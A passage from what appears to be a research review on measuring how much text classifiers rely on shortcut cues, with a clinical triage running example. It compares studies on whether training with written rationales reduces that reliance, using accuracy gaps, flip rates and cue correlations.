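Gap = accuracy where the shortcut works − accuracy where it fails

At the training site, the phrase rule gets all 900 notes of the first kind right and all 100 of the second kind wrong, a gap of 100 points. The student with 93% accuracy finds 30 of the 50 emergencies without the phrase, but still has a gap of 70 points. Its 30% accuracy on notes of the second kind has a margin of error of about nine points because there are only 100 of them.

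Negation produces a gap of this kind. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about chest X-rays. One baseline model answered 82.42% of all questions correctly, but only 43.13% of those with explicit negation.

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mentions of alcohol or smoking lead models to report drug use. The models read the social history section of a note and classified the patient's drug use as current, past or none. Among notes with no recorded drug use, a 70-billion-parameter model wrongly reported drug use in 66.2% of those that documented drinking and 28.8% of those that did not.

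The researchers also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on such notes. Its false positive rate fell from 73.1% to 32.4% in notes that documented drinking, and from 37.4% to 12.2% in notes that did not. Shortcut reliance therefore fell if measured by the gap between the two rates, which narrowed from 35.7 percentage points to 20.3, but rose if measured by their ratio, which increased from 2.0 to 2.7.

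The two groups of notes may also differ in other ways. For example, patients who drink could have longer or more complicated histories. Deleting the alcohol mentions lowered the fine-tuned model's false positive rate only from 32.4% to 26.9%, so the mentions themselves accounted for about a quarter of the gap.

How researchers choose the hard cases also affects the results. Herlihy and Rudinger used an algorithm to separate MedNLI examples that simple classifiers usually got right from more difficult ones. Their statement-only classifier scored 63% on the full test set and 40% on the difficult part. Some of this drop comes from the selection itself, because the algorithm excluded examples that similar classifiers usually got right.

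### Correlation between predictions and the cue

The phi coefficient measures how closely a classifier's predictions follow a cue. For two yes-or-no variables, it is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here, a is the number of notes that contain the phrase and receive an "emergency" prediction, and b is the number that contain it and do not. The numbers c and d are the same counts for notes without the phrase.

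At the training site, the phrase rule has a φ of 1 and the student with 93% accuracy has a φ of 0.94. But even a perfect classifier has a φ of 0.8, because the phrase is more common in emergencies there. A high correlation is therefore evidence of a shortcut only when it exceeds the correlation between the cue and the correct labels.

A better test set would include the phrase in half of the emergencies and half of the other notes, so a perfect classifier would have a φ of 0. Even then, a positive φ would not prove that the phrase caused the predictions, because a classifier that used "sweating" would also have a positive φ if sweating and chest pain tended to appear together. At the second site, every note contains the phrase, so φ is undefined and cannot measure reliance on the phrase, even though the phrase rule is wrong about half the patients there.

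### Planted cues

Researchers can control the cue by inserting one themselves. Suppose they add the meaningless code "ref-7" to 90% of emergency notes and 10% of other notes in the training data. They then test the classifier on notes with the same pattern and on notes with the pattern reversed. If the classifier follows the code for a share s of notes, and is equally accurate on the rest in both tests, then

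Accuracy drop = s × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8s

A drop of 20 points would mean that the code decided 25% of the predictions.

Grunenwald and colleagues simulated three of the ways a cue can become linked to a label. In the first, the label produces the cue, as when a nurse adds a standard phrase after deciding to send someone to hospital. In the second, the cue and the label have a common cause. For example, a specialist clinic might have both its own note template and sicker patients. In the third, the selection of examples creates the link, as it could in a dataset that included only patients who mentioned chest pain or were later admitted.

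Because the researchers know the code has no medical meaning, a drop is clear evidence that the classifier used it. Comparing training methods also requires a label-only student trained on the same altered notes. However, a planted code may be easier to spot, or easier to ignore, than a natural cue. A student could ignore "ref-7" and still give too much weight to "chest pain", which is medically relevant.

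### Edited pairs

An edited pair consists of a note and a copy in which the cue has changed but the correct label has not. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the prediction changes:

Flip rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x_i) ≠ f(x_i′)]

In this formula, x_i is the original note, x_i′ is the edited copy, and the bracketed term is 1 when the predictions differ and 0 when they match. If researchers replaced "chest pain" with "pain in the chest" in all 500 notes that contain it, the phrase rule's prediction would change for every note, giving a flip rate of 100%.

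Sakib and colleagues' 2026 gender experiments found flip rates of 9.7% to 53.5%. The researchers changed the gender in the instructions to the model but left the note unchanged. A note that mentioned "he" could therefore contradict the instructions, and some of the flips may reflect this conflict.

A low flip rate doesn't show that a model used the right evidence, because a classifier that sends every patient to the emergency department never changes its answer. *PSF-Med* (2026) makes the same point about questions on medical images, where a model can answer reworded questions consistently because it ignores the image. Researchers therefore also need edits that change the correct label. For example, they could rewrite the note about the 58-year-old man so that his chest pain began after lifting boxes, worsens when pressed and comes without sweating. The phrase rule would still predict an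 emergency.

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a public competition that used both edits that preserve a statement's meaning and edits that change it. Systems had to decide whether a statement followed from a breast cancer trial report or contradicted it. The organisers made 5,000 edited statements from 500 test statements. For example, one edit changed a treatment period of 14 days to "2 weeks", and another changed it to "3 hours".

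They calculated two scores, with y_i as the original statement, x_i as the edited one, and f as a prediction of 0 or 1:

Consistency = (1/N) · Σ (1 − |f(y_i) − f(x_i)|)

Faithfulness = (1/N) · Σ |f(y_i) − f(x_i)|

Consistency is measured on edits that keep the correct label, whether or not the system's answer is right. Faithfulness is measured on edits that reverse the label, and only for statements whose original version the system classified correctly. In this competition, faithfulness describes predictions, not written rationales.

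| System | F1 on original statements | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gemini Pro, no fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The first two systems performed almost equally on the original statements, but the fine-tuned one missed far more changes in meaning. The BART system changed its answer in only 3% of the cases where it should have, and in 61% of those where it should not have. Models below 7 billion parameters generally did worst, averaging 0.10 lower on F1 and 0.40 lower on faithfulness than models of 7 to 70 billion. Some teams had trained their systems on their own edited statements, so their scores may overstate how well those systems would handle unfamiliar edits.

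Deleting the cue is a cruder edit. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, tested classifiers that sort Reddit posts by the mental health forum they came from. In the anxiety forum, 69.3% of posts contained "anxiety" or a related word. Deleting the names of conditions from the test posts lowered F1 for anxiety by 8.6 to 25.4 points, depending on the model. These words are reasonable evidence of anxiety, but Huynh and Pham argue that early-warning tools are most valuable for people who have not yet named their condition.

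The drop can also be small. *MATCHA* (2026) reports a similar test on Chinese social media posts about seven disorders. When the researchers masked both disorder names and clinical terms, macro F1 fell from 0.953 to 0.936 on the posts with the most explicit cues, and from 0.842 to 0.833 on another set. These small drops don't prove that the remaining cues were clinical. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* points out that when labels come from forums, high accuracy shows that a model can tell communities apart by their language, not that it can diagnose people.

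Deleting words also makes the text shorter and less natural, which could lower accuracy by itself. Deleting random words controls for this. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) combined several classifiers of Reddit posts and studied cases in which the combination corrected one member's mistake. Deleting the five words on which the correct and mistaken members differed most undid 58% of these corrections, compared with 12% for deleting five random words.

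### Testing at another hospital

Testing at another hospital is the closest to actual use. This test measures how much accuracy drops from the first hospital to the second. For the phrase rule, it drops 40 percentage points, from 90% to 50%.

*Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a classifier trained on emergency triage notes from a large Melbourne hospital. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at different levels of recall and is informative when cases are rare. It was 0.84 on notes from the same period, 0.84 on notes from the next four years, and 0.78 at a regional hospital 150 kilometres outside the city. ROC-AUC was 0.99 in all three tests, so it did not reflect the decline.

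The two hospitals differed in both wording and patients. Regional notes were about twice as long, and words such as "taken", "mg" and "panadol" (a brand of paracetamol) were distributed differently there. The researchers concluded that self-harm by taking medication was probably more common in the region. A classifier could do worse on such patients without using any shortcut. For example, a triage classifier that is right for 95% of clear cases and 75% of ambiguous ones would be 93% accurate at a hospital where 90% of cases are clear and 85% accurate at one where 50% are, because of the difference in patients alone.

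A small drop can also mislead. If nurses at both hospitals used "chest pain" the same way, the phrase rule would still score 90% at the second.

Reported drops in performance between institutions vary widely. *Generalizable clinical note section identification with large language models* describes models that find the sections of a note, such as the social history. Their F1 reaches 0.90 at the institution that supplied the training data and can fall to 0.6 elsewhere, partly because note-taking habits differ. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports a smaller drop for a model that identifies sleep patients' other illnesses. Its macro F1 was 0.92 on notes from Bern and 0.88 on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, an American dataset. Doctors in Bern often list risk factors together in one section, and according to the paper, the model may have learned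 to rely on this habit.

There is less direct evidence about templates. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, removing templated and copied text changed model performance only slightly. The paper suggests that removing this text might also make models more robust, but leaves tests across institutions to future work.

### Word-importance scores

Researchers often look for shortcuts by calculating how much each word contributed to a prediction. SHAP, a common method, takes the difference between a model's output for one note and its average output, and divides that difference among the words in the note. Rozova and colleagues used it to examine a note about a patient with a history of self-harm and "no new lacerations". The classifier gave a 99% probability of current self-harm, which SHAP attributed largely to terms such as "self harm" and "superficial lac".

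Such scores help researchers find a suspicious word, but they don't show what the model would do if the word changed. Suppose a classifier predicts an emergency whenever a note contains "chest pain" or "sweating". If a note contains both, SHAP gives each term half the credit relative to a note with neither, but deleting only one leaves the prediction unchanged. Only an edit can reveal this, which is why Boulila and colleagues followed their importance scores with deletions.

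### How accuracy and shortcut reliance can rise together

Accuracy on a same-source test is an average dominated by cases where the shortcut works. At the training site,

Accuracy = 0.9 × (accuracy where the phrase works) + 0.1 × (accuracy where it fails)

Suppose the phrase "chest pain" points to the correct label in 900 of 1,000 test notes. A one-point gain in accuracy on those notes then offsets a nine-point loss on the other 100. A student trained only on labels gets 800 of the 900 right and 60 of the 100, so its accuracy is 86% and the gap between the two groups is 29 points. Another student, trained on shallow rationales that keep repeating "chest pain", learns to follow the phrase every time. Its accuracy is higher, at 90%, but its gap is 100 points. On a shifted test where the phrase misleads in half the notes, the first student would score 74% and the second 50%.

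Same-source scores can also rise because the test contains copies of training text. In the Reddit data that Boulila and colleagues used, a standard random split left 50.2% of test posts as either a reworded version of a training post or the original of one. Even after a filter removed posts with similar wording, this was true of 30.0% of the remaining test posts. A student model could do well on these posts by memorizing phrases, even if it had learned little about mental health.

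Huynh and Pham's results show how much a same-source ranking can mislead. On the original posts, a fine-tuned three-billion-parameter model had an F1 for anxiety of 0.812, compared with 0.806 for GPT-5.6-luna (a commercial model not trained on the posts) and 0.781 for a simple word-based classifier. After the researchers deleted the names of conditions, the fine-tuned model fell to 0.559, below GPT-5.6-luna at 0.720 and the word-based classifier at 0.632. Fine-tuning on posts that so often name the condition may have taught the model to depend on the name. But the three models also differ in size and design, so Huynh and Pham propose fine-tuning the same model twice, once on the original posts and once with the names removed.

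## Experiments with known shortcuts in general text

Two early studies directly measured whether training on rationales reduces reliance on shortcuts. One found large reductions, while the other found that rationales sometimes increased this reliance. Both used general English text and mostly human-written rationales, and trained models that are now old. Later researchers have tested newer student models and rationales from larger models, but their experiments usually lacked either a known shortcut or a control model trained only on labels.

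### A cue that always predicts the label

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) built training sets in which one irrelevant cue always predicted the label. They used four binary classification tasks: whether a factual claim is true (CREAK), whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), which of two sentences makes more sense (ComVE), and whether a social media post is offensive (SBIC).

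Three of the main cues were simple properties of the input: above-average length, a first verb in the present tense, and a plural first noun. The fourth cue, which a person would struggle to notice, was membership in one of two clusters that an algorithm had formed from numerical representations of the texts. The researchers planted each cue without editing any text, by selecting 500 examples that had the cue and one label, and 500 that had neither. A student could therefore get all 1,000 training examples right from the cue alone. The 500 test examples came from the original data, where most of the cues had little connection to the label.

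Each student learned to give either the label alone or a human-written rationale followed by the label (rationale-first training). The researchers also trained both kinds of student on 1,000 ordinary examples, then measured how much accuracy dropped when the training set contained the cue. The table shows the results for GPT-3 Davinci, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. In each cell, the first number is for label-only training and the second is for rationale-first training. The last two columns are averages over the four cues.

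| Task | Accuracy with no planted cue (%) | Drop caused by the cue (points) | Correlation between predictions and cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 → 95.6 | 5.1 → 3.9 | 0.140 → 0.095 |
| CREAK | 84.2 → 85.0 | 15.1 → 6.0 | 0.540 → 0.232 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6 → 89.2 | 20.3 → 4.9 | 0.494 → 0.179 |
| SBIC | 79.0 → 75.0 | 11.2 → 4.7 | 0.363 → 0.161 |

Across the four tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.384 to 0.167. Without a planted cue, rationales lowered scores by between 1 and 4 points on three tasks and raised them by less than a point on CREAK. Those results alone would suggest that rationales are useless or slightly harmful.

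The drops slightly overstate the benefit of rationales, because students trained with them often started from a lower accuracy. On SBIC, the drop was 6.5 points smaller with rationales, but accuracy after training on the cue was only 2.5 points higher. On ComVE, that accuracy was 0.2 points lower with rationales. The clear gains in accuracy were on CREAK (10.0 points) and e-SNLI (13.0 points). The SBIC correlation is also uncertain, because the paper reports two values for the student trained with rationales on the length cue, 0.166 in one place and 0.670 in another. The higher value would raise the task's average to 0.287.

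Rationales helped most where the label-only student had relied heavily on the cue. The correlation between that student's predictions and the cue averaged 0.470 in the cases where rationales raised accuracy and 0.128 in the cases where they lowered it.

### Cues that are words

None of the four main cues is a lexical shortcut, because none is a word or phrase. Ludan and colleagues also tested one cue specific to each task. Two of these were lexical, and they produced opposite results.

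On e-SNLI, the cue was the presence of words such as "woman" or "girl". The student trained only on labels was 55.8% accurate, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.684 with the cue. With rationales, accuracy was 86.6% and the correlation was 0.080. On SBIC, the cue was the "@" sign that marks a username, which appeared in every offensive training post and in no others. With rationales, the correlation fell only from 0.991 to 0.915, and accuracy fell from 42.6% to 38.3%.

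The paper suggests that "@" was unusually easy to learn because the student only had to detect one token. The rationales may also have been too shallow. In one example, the rationale for a harmless post is "this post does not imply anything offensive", which only restates the label. A student could generate that sentence just because the post has no "@", as with the shallow teacher's rationales in the "chest pain" example. The e-SNLI rationales refer to the people and actions in the sentences, so the student could not write them from the cue alone.

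### Weaker cues and more examples

Real shortcuts rarely predict the label perfectly, so Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of the cluster cue on e-SNLI by adding examples that contradicted it. They trained Davinci on 1,000 or 4,000 examples. The table gives its percentage accuracy after training on labels alone and the change, in points, when training included rationales.

| Correlation between cue and label | 1,000 examples, label-only | 1,000 examples, change with rationales | 4,000 examples, label-only | 4,000 examples, change with rationales |
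|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.4 | −4.6 | 94.4 | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | 85.8 | −3.0 | 90.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 84.2 | +2.8 | 88.4 | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | 81.0 | +5.8 | 83.2 | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | 61.4 | +18.4 | 58.8 | +28.8 |

Rationales began to improve accuracy when the correlation between the cue and the label reached about 0.8. "Chest pain" and emergencies have the same correlation in the invented triage data, so a hospital with such data would be close to the point where rationales neither help nor hurt. When the cue was weak, rationales lowered accuracy by 4.6 points at both sizes.

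Small differences in this table may be noise. In the paper's main results, which also include the perfect cue with 1,000 examples, both students scored about nine points higher than they did here (70.6% and 89.2%), although the gap between them was almost the same. The comparison between 1,000 and 4,000 examples has another problem, because to save money the researchers went through the larger set only once instead of four times, and used a higher learning rate.

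Even so, more examples of a perfect cue seemed to make rationales more useful. The researchers repeated four experiments on ComVE and SBIC in which rationales had made little difference. With 1,000 examples, label-only students were on average 1.0 point more accurate than students trained with rationales. With 4,000, they were 8.4 points less accurate, mostly because their own accuracy had fallen.

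### Smaller students

A hospital would not train a 175-billion-parameter student model. Ludan and colleagues repeated the main experiments with several smaller models, and their average results across the four tasks and four cues were less encouraging.

| Student | Parameters (billions) | Effect of rationales on accuracy, no cue (points) | Effect of rationales on accuracy, planted cue (points) | Correlation with cue |
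|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 0.22 | −19.0 | −12.3 | 0.49 → 0.31 |
| OPT | 1.3 | −5.4 | +0.5 | 0.49 → 0.30 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 | −13.2 | +1.8 | 0.73 → 0.61 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 | −6.4 | +5.1 | 0.68 → 0.51 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13 | −5.1 | +8.5 | 0.56 → 0.33 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 | −1.8 | +6.3 | 0.38 → 0.17 |

The correlation with the cue fell for every student, including T5-base, which is the size of Hsieh and colleagues' smallest student. But on e-SNLI with a planted cue, T5-base's accuracy also fell, from 68.2% without rationales to 45.2% with them, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A student that guesses at random has a correlation of 0 with any cue and loses no accuracy when the cue is removed. Both measures of shortcut reliance can therefore improve because the student can no longer do the task, so they mean little without its accuracy.

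Ludan and colleagues think that small models lose accuracy because they struggle to write good rationales. They did not test parallel targets or label-first training, two setups in which a poor rationale cannot lead directly to a wrong label.

### Machine-written and mismatched rationales

For CREAK and e-SNLI, Ludan and colleagues also used Davinci to generate rationales, starting from ten human-written examples. Davinci was given the correct labels, so the rationales were label-conditioned. Compared with label-only training, Davinci's rationales raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 points on e-SNLI, while human rationales raised it by 10.0 and 13.1 points. Davinci's rationales reduced the correlation with the cue slightly more than the human ones on CREAK (by 0.347 against 0.308) and less on e-SNLI (by 0.223 against 0.316).

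The rationales evidently didn't need to be written by humans. But the teacher and the student were the same very large model, so the result doesn't show that a small student would benefit in the same way from a larger model's rationales.

In another test, the researchers gave each training example a rationale from a different example with the same label. For three of the cues, these were the average accuracies (%):

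| Task | Label-only | Mismatched rationales | Correct rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 68.1 | 72.6 | 79.7 |
| e-SNLI | 75.4 | 76.6 | 84.3 |

Mismatched rationales provided a little over a quarter of the benefit. Ludan and colleagues suggest that even irrelevant text may distract the student from the cue. The student may also have learned something about the labels from the swapped rationales, since rationales for the same label tend to share wording.

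When signs are ignored, the correlations average 0.40 on CREAK and 0.34 on e-SNLI for mismatched rationales, compared with 0.25 and 0.19 for correct ones. The signed averages for mismatched rationales, 0.116 and 0.134, are misleadingly lower than those for correct rationales because negative correlations with the cluster cue cancelled out positive ones. Those correlations were −0.427 on CREAK and −0.303 on e-SNLI, which means the students were partly following the cue in reverse.

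### Cues that were already in the data

*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) used naturally occurring shortcuts. Its main task was based on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs to which e-SNLI adds human rationales. The student had to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

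SNLI has strong natural cues. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a model given only the second sentence of each pair was 61.6% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Classifiers given only the second sentence had almost the same accuracy on MedNLI, so SNLI resembles at least one clinical dataset in this respect.

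Ross and colleagues found 3,496 features of the SNLI training data that were statistically associated with a label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" were associated with contradiction, and high word overlap between the two sentences was associated with the second following from the first. They then picked out 333 hard test items, in which such cues pointed to a wrong label, and 76 easy ones, in which the cues pointed to the right label. They did the same for CQA, the set of commonsense questions, and found only 43 cues.

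The students were six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters. Each training example appeared twice, once with the label alone (label-only training) and once with the label followed by a human rationale (label-first training). As in distilling step-by-step, the label never depends on a rationale that the student has written.

The researchers trained more than 700 models on 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI examples or 1,000 to 7,598 CQA questions. With small SNLI training sets, rationales generally made the BART and GPT-2 students more robust. With large sets, most students did worse on hard items with rationales than without, and the gap between easy and hard items tended to widen. BART-large, with about 400 million parameters, was an exception.

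The T5 students did not follow this pattern and did worse with rationales at every training size on HANS, a test set that targets misleading similarities between sentences. But with rationales, the gap between easy and hard items narrowed for T5-large when it had at least 5,000 training examples. On CQA the effects varied by model, though rationales tended to hurt the smaller students and both T5 models when the researchers used all the training data. Within each model family, the larger model usually benefited more.

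Ross and colleagues also compared changes in same-source accuracy with changes on the robustness tests. For some tests, the correlation was only about 0.5, so gains in same-source accuracy did not reliably predict gains in robustness, even within the same models.

### The shuffled-rationale control

To test whether the content of the rationales mattered, Ross and colleagues shuffled them so that they no longer explained their inputs. If rationales helped only through regularisation, by making it harder for the student to fit its training labels too closely, then shuffled rationales should have helped too. These are the results for BART-large with 1,000 SNLI examples, averaged over five training runs:

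| Test | Label-only | Change with real rationales | Change with shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source accuracy (%) | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Accuracy on hard items (%) | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| Gap between easy and hard items (points) | 14.70 | −2.04 | +4.15 |
| Accuracy on pairs that people edited to change the label (%) | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| Accuracy on HANS (%) | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |

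With real rationales, the student got about seven more of the 333 hard items right, a gain of about 2 points with a standard error of 0.91. Shuffled rationales lowered accuracy on these items by 2.51 points, with a standard error of 1.60. The changes in the gap between easy and hard items are less certain because there were few easy items. On HANS, the student performed no better than chance with or without rationales, so the small changes there are weak evidence about its reliance on shortcuts.

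The results suggest that regularisation is not the whole explanation. BART-base showed the same pattern, gaining 1.41 points on hard items from real rationales and losing 4.40 from shuffled ones. T5-large gained from neither. Regularisation could still contribute, because learning to write rationales for the wrong sentences may do harm that outweighs any benefit from it. This would fit the small gain that Ludan and colleagues saw from mismatched rationales, which probably did less damage because each kept its original label.

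Rationales that were relevant to the input could also lower accuracy. On CQA, the researchers compared rationales that explain why the correct answer is right with rationales that explain why the other options are wrong. The first kind raised BART-large's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points, and the second lowered it by 3.7. Cutting the longer rationales to a similar length reduced the loss to 1.7 points. This suggests that triage rationales should support the chosen category rather than rule out the other 11. However, the evidence is thin, and one GPT-2 model did best with rationales that combined both kinds of argument.

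### How far the two studies conflict

The designs differed in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Ludan and colleagues | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | One planted cue, usually a perfect predictor | Many natural cues, each an imperfect predictor |
| Training examples | 1,000, or 4,000 in some experiments | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Student size | About 0.1 to 175 billion parameters | About 0.1 to 0.8 billion parameters |
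| Order | Rationale, then label | Label, then rationale, mixed with label-only examples |

The studies mostly agree that rationales can reduce reliance on shortcuts with 1,000 examples. With more data, their findings seem to conflict, as Ludan and colleagues found larger benefits and Ross and colleagues often found harm.

Cue strength could explain much of this. If a planted cue always matches the label, extra examples teach a label-only student to rely on it more. Natural cues have exceptions, which a label-only student can learn from as it sees more examples. Ludan and colleagues' own results with a weak cue are closer to those of Ross and colleagues. At a cue-label correlation of 0.2, rationales lowered accuracy, and predictions followed the cue slightly more closely with rationales (0.097) than without them (0.044).

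Model size also explains some of the difference, since both studies found that small students benefited less. The order of the outputs may matter even more for small students, as results for BART-base suggest. Both groups trained BART-base on 1,000 ordinary examples with the same kind of human rationales. Rationales reduced its accuracy from 85.6% to 46.2% in Ludan and colleagues' two-label version of the task, but raised it from 75.4% to 75.6% in Ross and colleagues' three-label version.

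Rationale-first training may have caused the collapse, but Ross and colleagues also kept a label-only copy of each example and trained for up to 50 epochs instead of four. Neither study varied these choices one at a time.

The results of Ross and colleagues are probably the better guide for a small clinical student model, because clinical cues are usually imperfect and clinical datasets can be large. The Alberta triage dataset has tens of thousands of notes, which is closer to the training sizes at which rationales tended to do harm. But Ross and colleagues used human rationales and general text, so their results can't show whether a teacher's rationales would harm a triage classifier.

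### Newer students and written reasoning

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) tested a newer three-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-3B. One of their tasks, PrOntoQA, asks whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. The shortcut was everyday knowledge that the model had learned before fine-tuning. In the training data and the same-source test, the statements agreed with common sense. For the shifted test, the researchers swapped parts of the statements so that common sense no longer helped.

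They compared training on answers alone with training on written reasoning followed by the answer. They also tried removing the shortcut, by having GPT-4o-mini replace the things and events in each problem with random letters. With nearly all the data available for training, the accuracies (%) were:

| Training | Same-source test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 100.00 | 58.00 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 100.00 | 74.00 |
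| Answers only, with letters | 99.25 | 91.50 |
| Reasoning, then answer, with letters | 99.50 | 93.00 |

The first two students were indistinguishable on the same-source test but 16 points apart on the shifted test, so written reasoning reduced the damage from the shortcut. Replacing the names helped about twice as much, and once they were replaced, the reasoning added only 1.5 points.

PrOntoQA suits written reasoning because each answer depends on a chain of deductions, which triage usually doesn't require. Replacing the names would also work poorly for clinical shortcuts such as "chest pain", because a classifier needs those words as input, and a larger model would have to rewrite every new note.

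In other experiments, a larger model did write the rationales, but no one planted a cue. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* that student models can learn to go straight from question to answer even when their training includes a rationale. They trained the students on GPT-3.5 rationales for a mixed set of reasoning tasks, then tested them on the same tasks and four other benchmarks.

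A seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 student scored 58.5% on the original tasks after rationale-first training and 44.6% after distilling step-by-step. On the other benchmarks, rationale-first training did worse, averaging 40.7% against 44.0%. Testing only on same-source data would again have favored the method that did worse elsewhere. But the benchmarks differ in subject and difficulty as well as in any shortcuts, and the comparison included no student trained only on labels, so it can't show whether either method reduced reliance on shortcuts.

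Xie and colleagues' own method trains the student to answer from correct rationales and to rewrite incorrect ones. It also gives more weight to examples whose rationale and answer the student predicts easily. With this method, the LLaMA 2 student averaged 48.7% on the other benchmarks. With a Mistral-7B student, an existing method scored slightly higher than theirs.

*SCOTT* (2023) had tried more directly to stop the student from answering from the question alone. The teacher receives a wrong answer and writes a rationale for it, and the student learns to give that answer when it reads that rationale. The same question can then lead to different answers, depending on the rationale. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, however, students trained this way had the lowest average accuracy. The method also can't help when the student has used a shortcut to write the rationale, because the label is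 then based on the same shortcut.

Shortcuts can also affect how much models use their written reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on artificial arithmetic problems with written steps. When a problem offered a shortcut to the answer, the models depended less on the steps they had written.

Training on data that contains shortcuts can also make a model's reasoning worse. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning on such data to train a model to answer questions about what people believe. Another language model rated the logical consistency of the trained model's reasoning at 1.0 out of 10, down from 4.5 before training. The training did not use a teacher's rationales, so a student that copies good rationales might not deteriorate in the same way.

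Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, trained two models to explain their answers and tested how well the explanations carried over to data from other sources. They found that the choice of training dataset affected performance more than the method for selecting examples from it. They did not test whether learning to write explanations weakens a particular shortcut.

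### Constraining the evidence directly

Researchers can try to change the features that the classifier uses to choose the label, rather than adding a written rationale as an extra output. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) tested this approach on images, using highlighted regions instead of written rationales.

The training alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary training on labels. In the second, the model processes a copy of the image with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and an added layer learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the copy. This layer sits between the part of the model that extracts features and the part that chooses the label, so the label depends on the layer's output.

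One of their datasets contained simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads. For one test, the researchers planted a square in the top left corner of every fox image and in the top right corner of every cat image. They planted similar squares in images of triangles and in photographs of two bird species. On clean test images, models trained with their method were consistently more accurate than models trained on labels alone or with an older method that penalises a model when its most influential pixels differ from the highlighted ones.

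They also removed the animals' bodies to test whether the models had learned the shape of the head. Among models trained on 100 balanced images without planted squares, accuracy on the heads alone was 62.3% for label-only models, 60.6% for models trained with the penalty, and 81.3% for models trained with the new method.

The older method adds an explanation loss to the label loss, as distilling step-by-step does. Tao and Shokri argue that the two losses can push the parameters in opposite directions and partly cancel out. With 500 images, their model reached 79.6% accuracy when trained on both losses at once and 87.4% when the steps alternated. With 50 images there was no difference. Written rationales may not conflict with labels in the same way, because the rationale loss doesn't specify which parts of the input should influence the label.

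Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't force a model to use only the right evidence. The method also requires someone to highlight that evidence. They leave extending it to language models for future work.

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the clinical problem, but used one written principle for the whole task instead of a rationale for each case. The student model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, classified artificial patient histories into one of five diagnoses. Some histories included an early diagnostic suggestion that added no clinical evidence. The suggestion was right in 70% of the training histories that had one, but always misleading in the shifted test.

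The principle told the student to treat suggestions as hypotheses, not as evidence. The researchers trained on three versions of each example, using the loss

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

Here L₀ is the usual label loss, L₊ is the label loss when the sound principle precedes the example, and L₋ is the label loss when a misleading principle precedes it. The minus sign discourages the student from using the misleading principle to reach the correct label, and λ and γ set the weights. The researchers compared this method with three simpler uses of the same principles. No student saw any principle during testing.

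| Training | Accuracy with no suggestion (%) | Accuracy with a misleading suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 65.8 | 37.0 |
| Sound principle before each example | 64.0 | 43.7 |
| Both principles in one instruction | 58.7 | 20.7 |
| All three versions, with no minus sign | 68.1 | 40.9 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 68.2 | 45.2 |

Their method was the most accurate on both tests, but a misleading suggestion still lowered its accuracy by 23.0 points, compared with 28.8 for label-only training. Putting the sound principle before each training example reduced the drop to 20.3 points, although overall accuracy was lower. Naming the shortcut and telling the student to avoid it worked poorly, so a rationale that mentions a shortcut may not weaken it.

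The experiment combined medical text, a known cue and a label-only control. It did not include students trained on a rationale for each patient, so it does not show whether such students would have resisted the misleading suggestions any better.

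## Clinical studies that compare accuracy with and without rationales

Other clinical researchers do train students on a rationale for each patient, but they mostly measure accuracy on same-source tests.

The most detailed comparison is Reason2Decide, the triage study by Hasan and colleagues. It compares label-only training with distilling step-by-step, which uses rationales as an auxiliary training target, and with the researchers' own rationale-based method, which adds several steps.

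### The triage notes and the teacher

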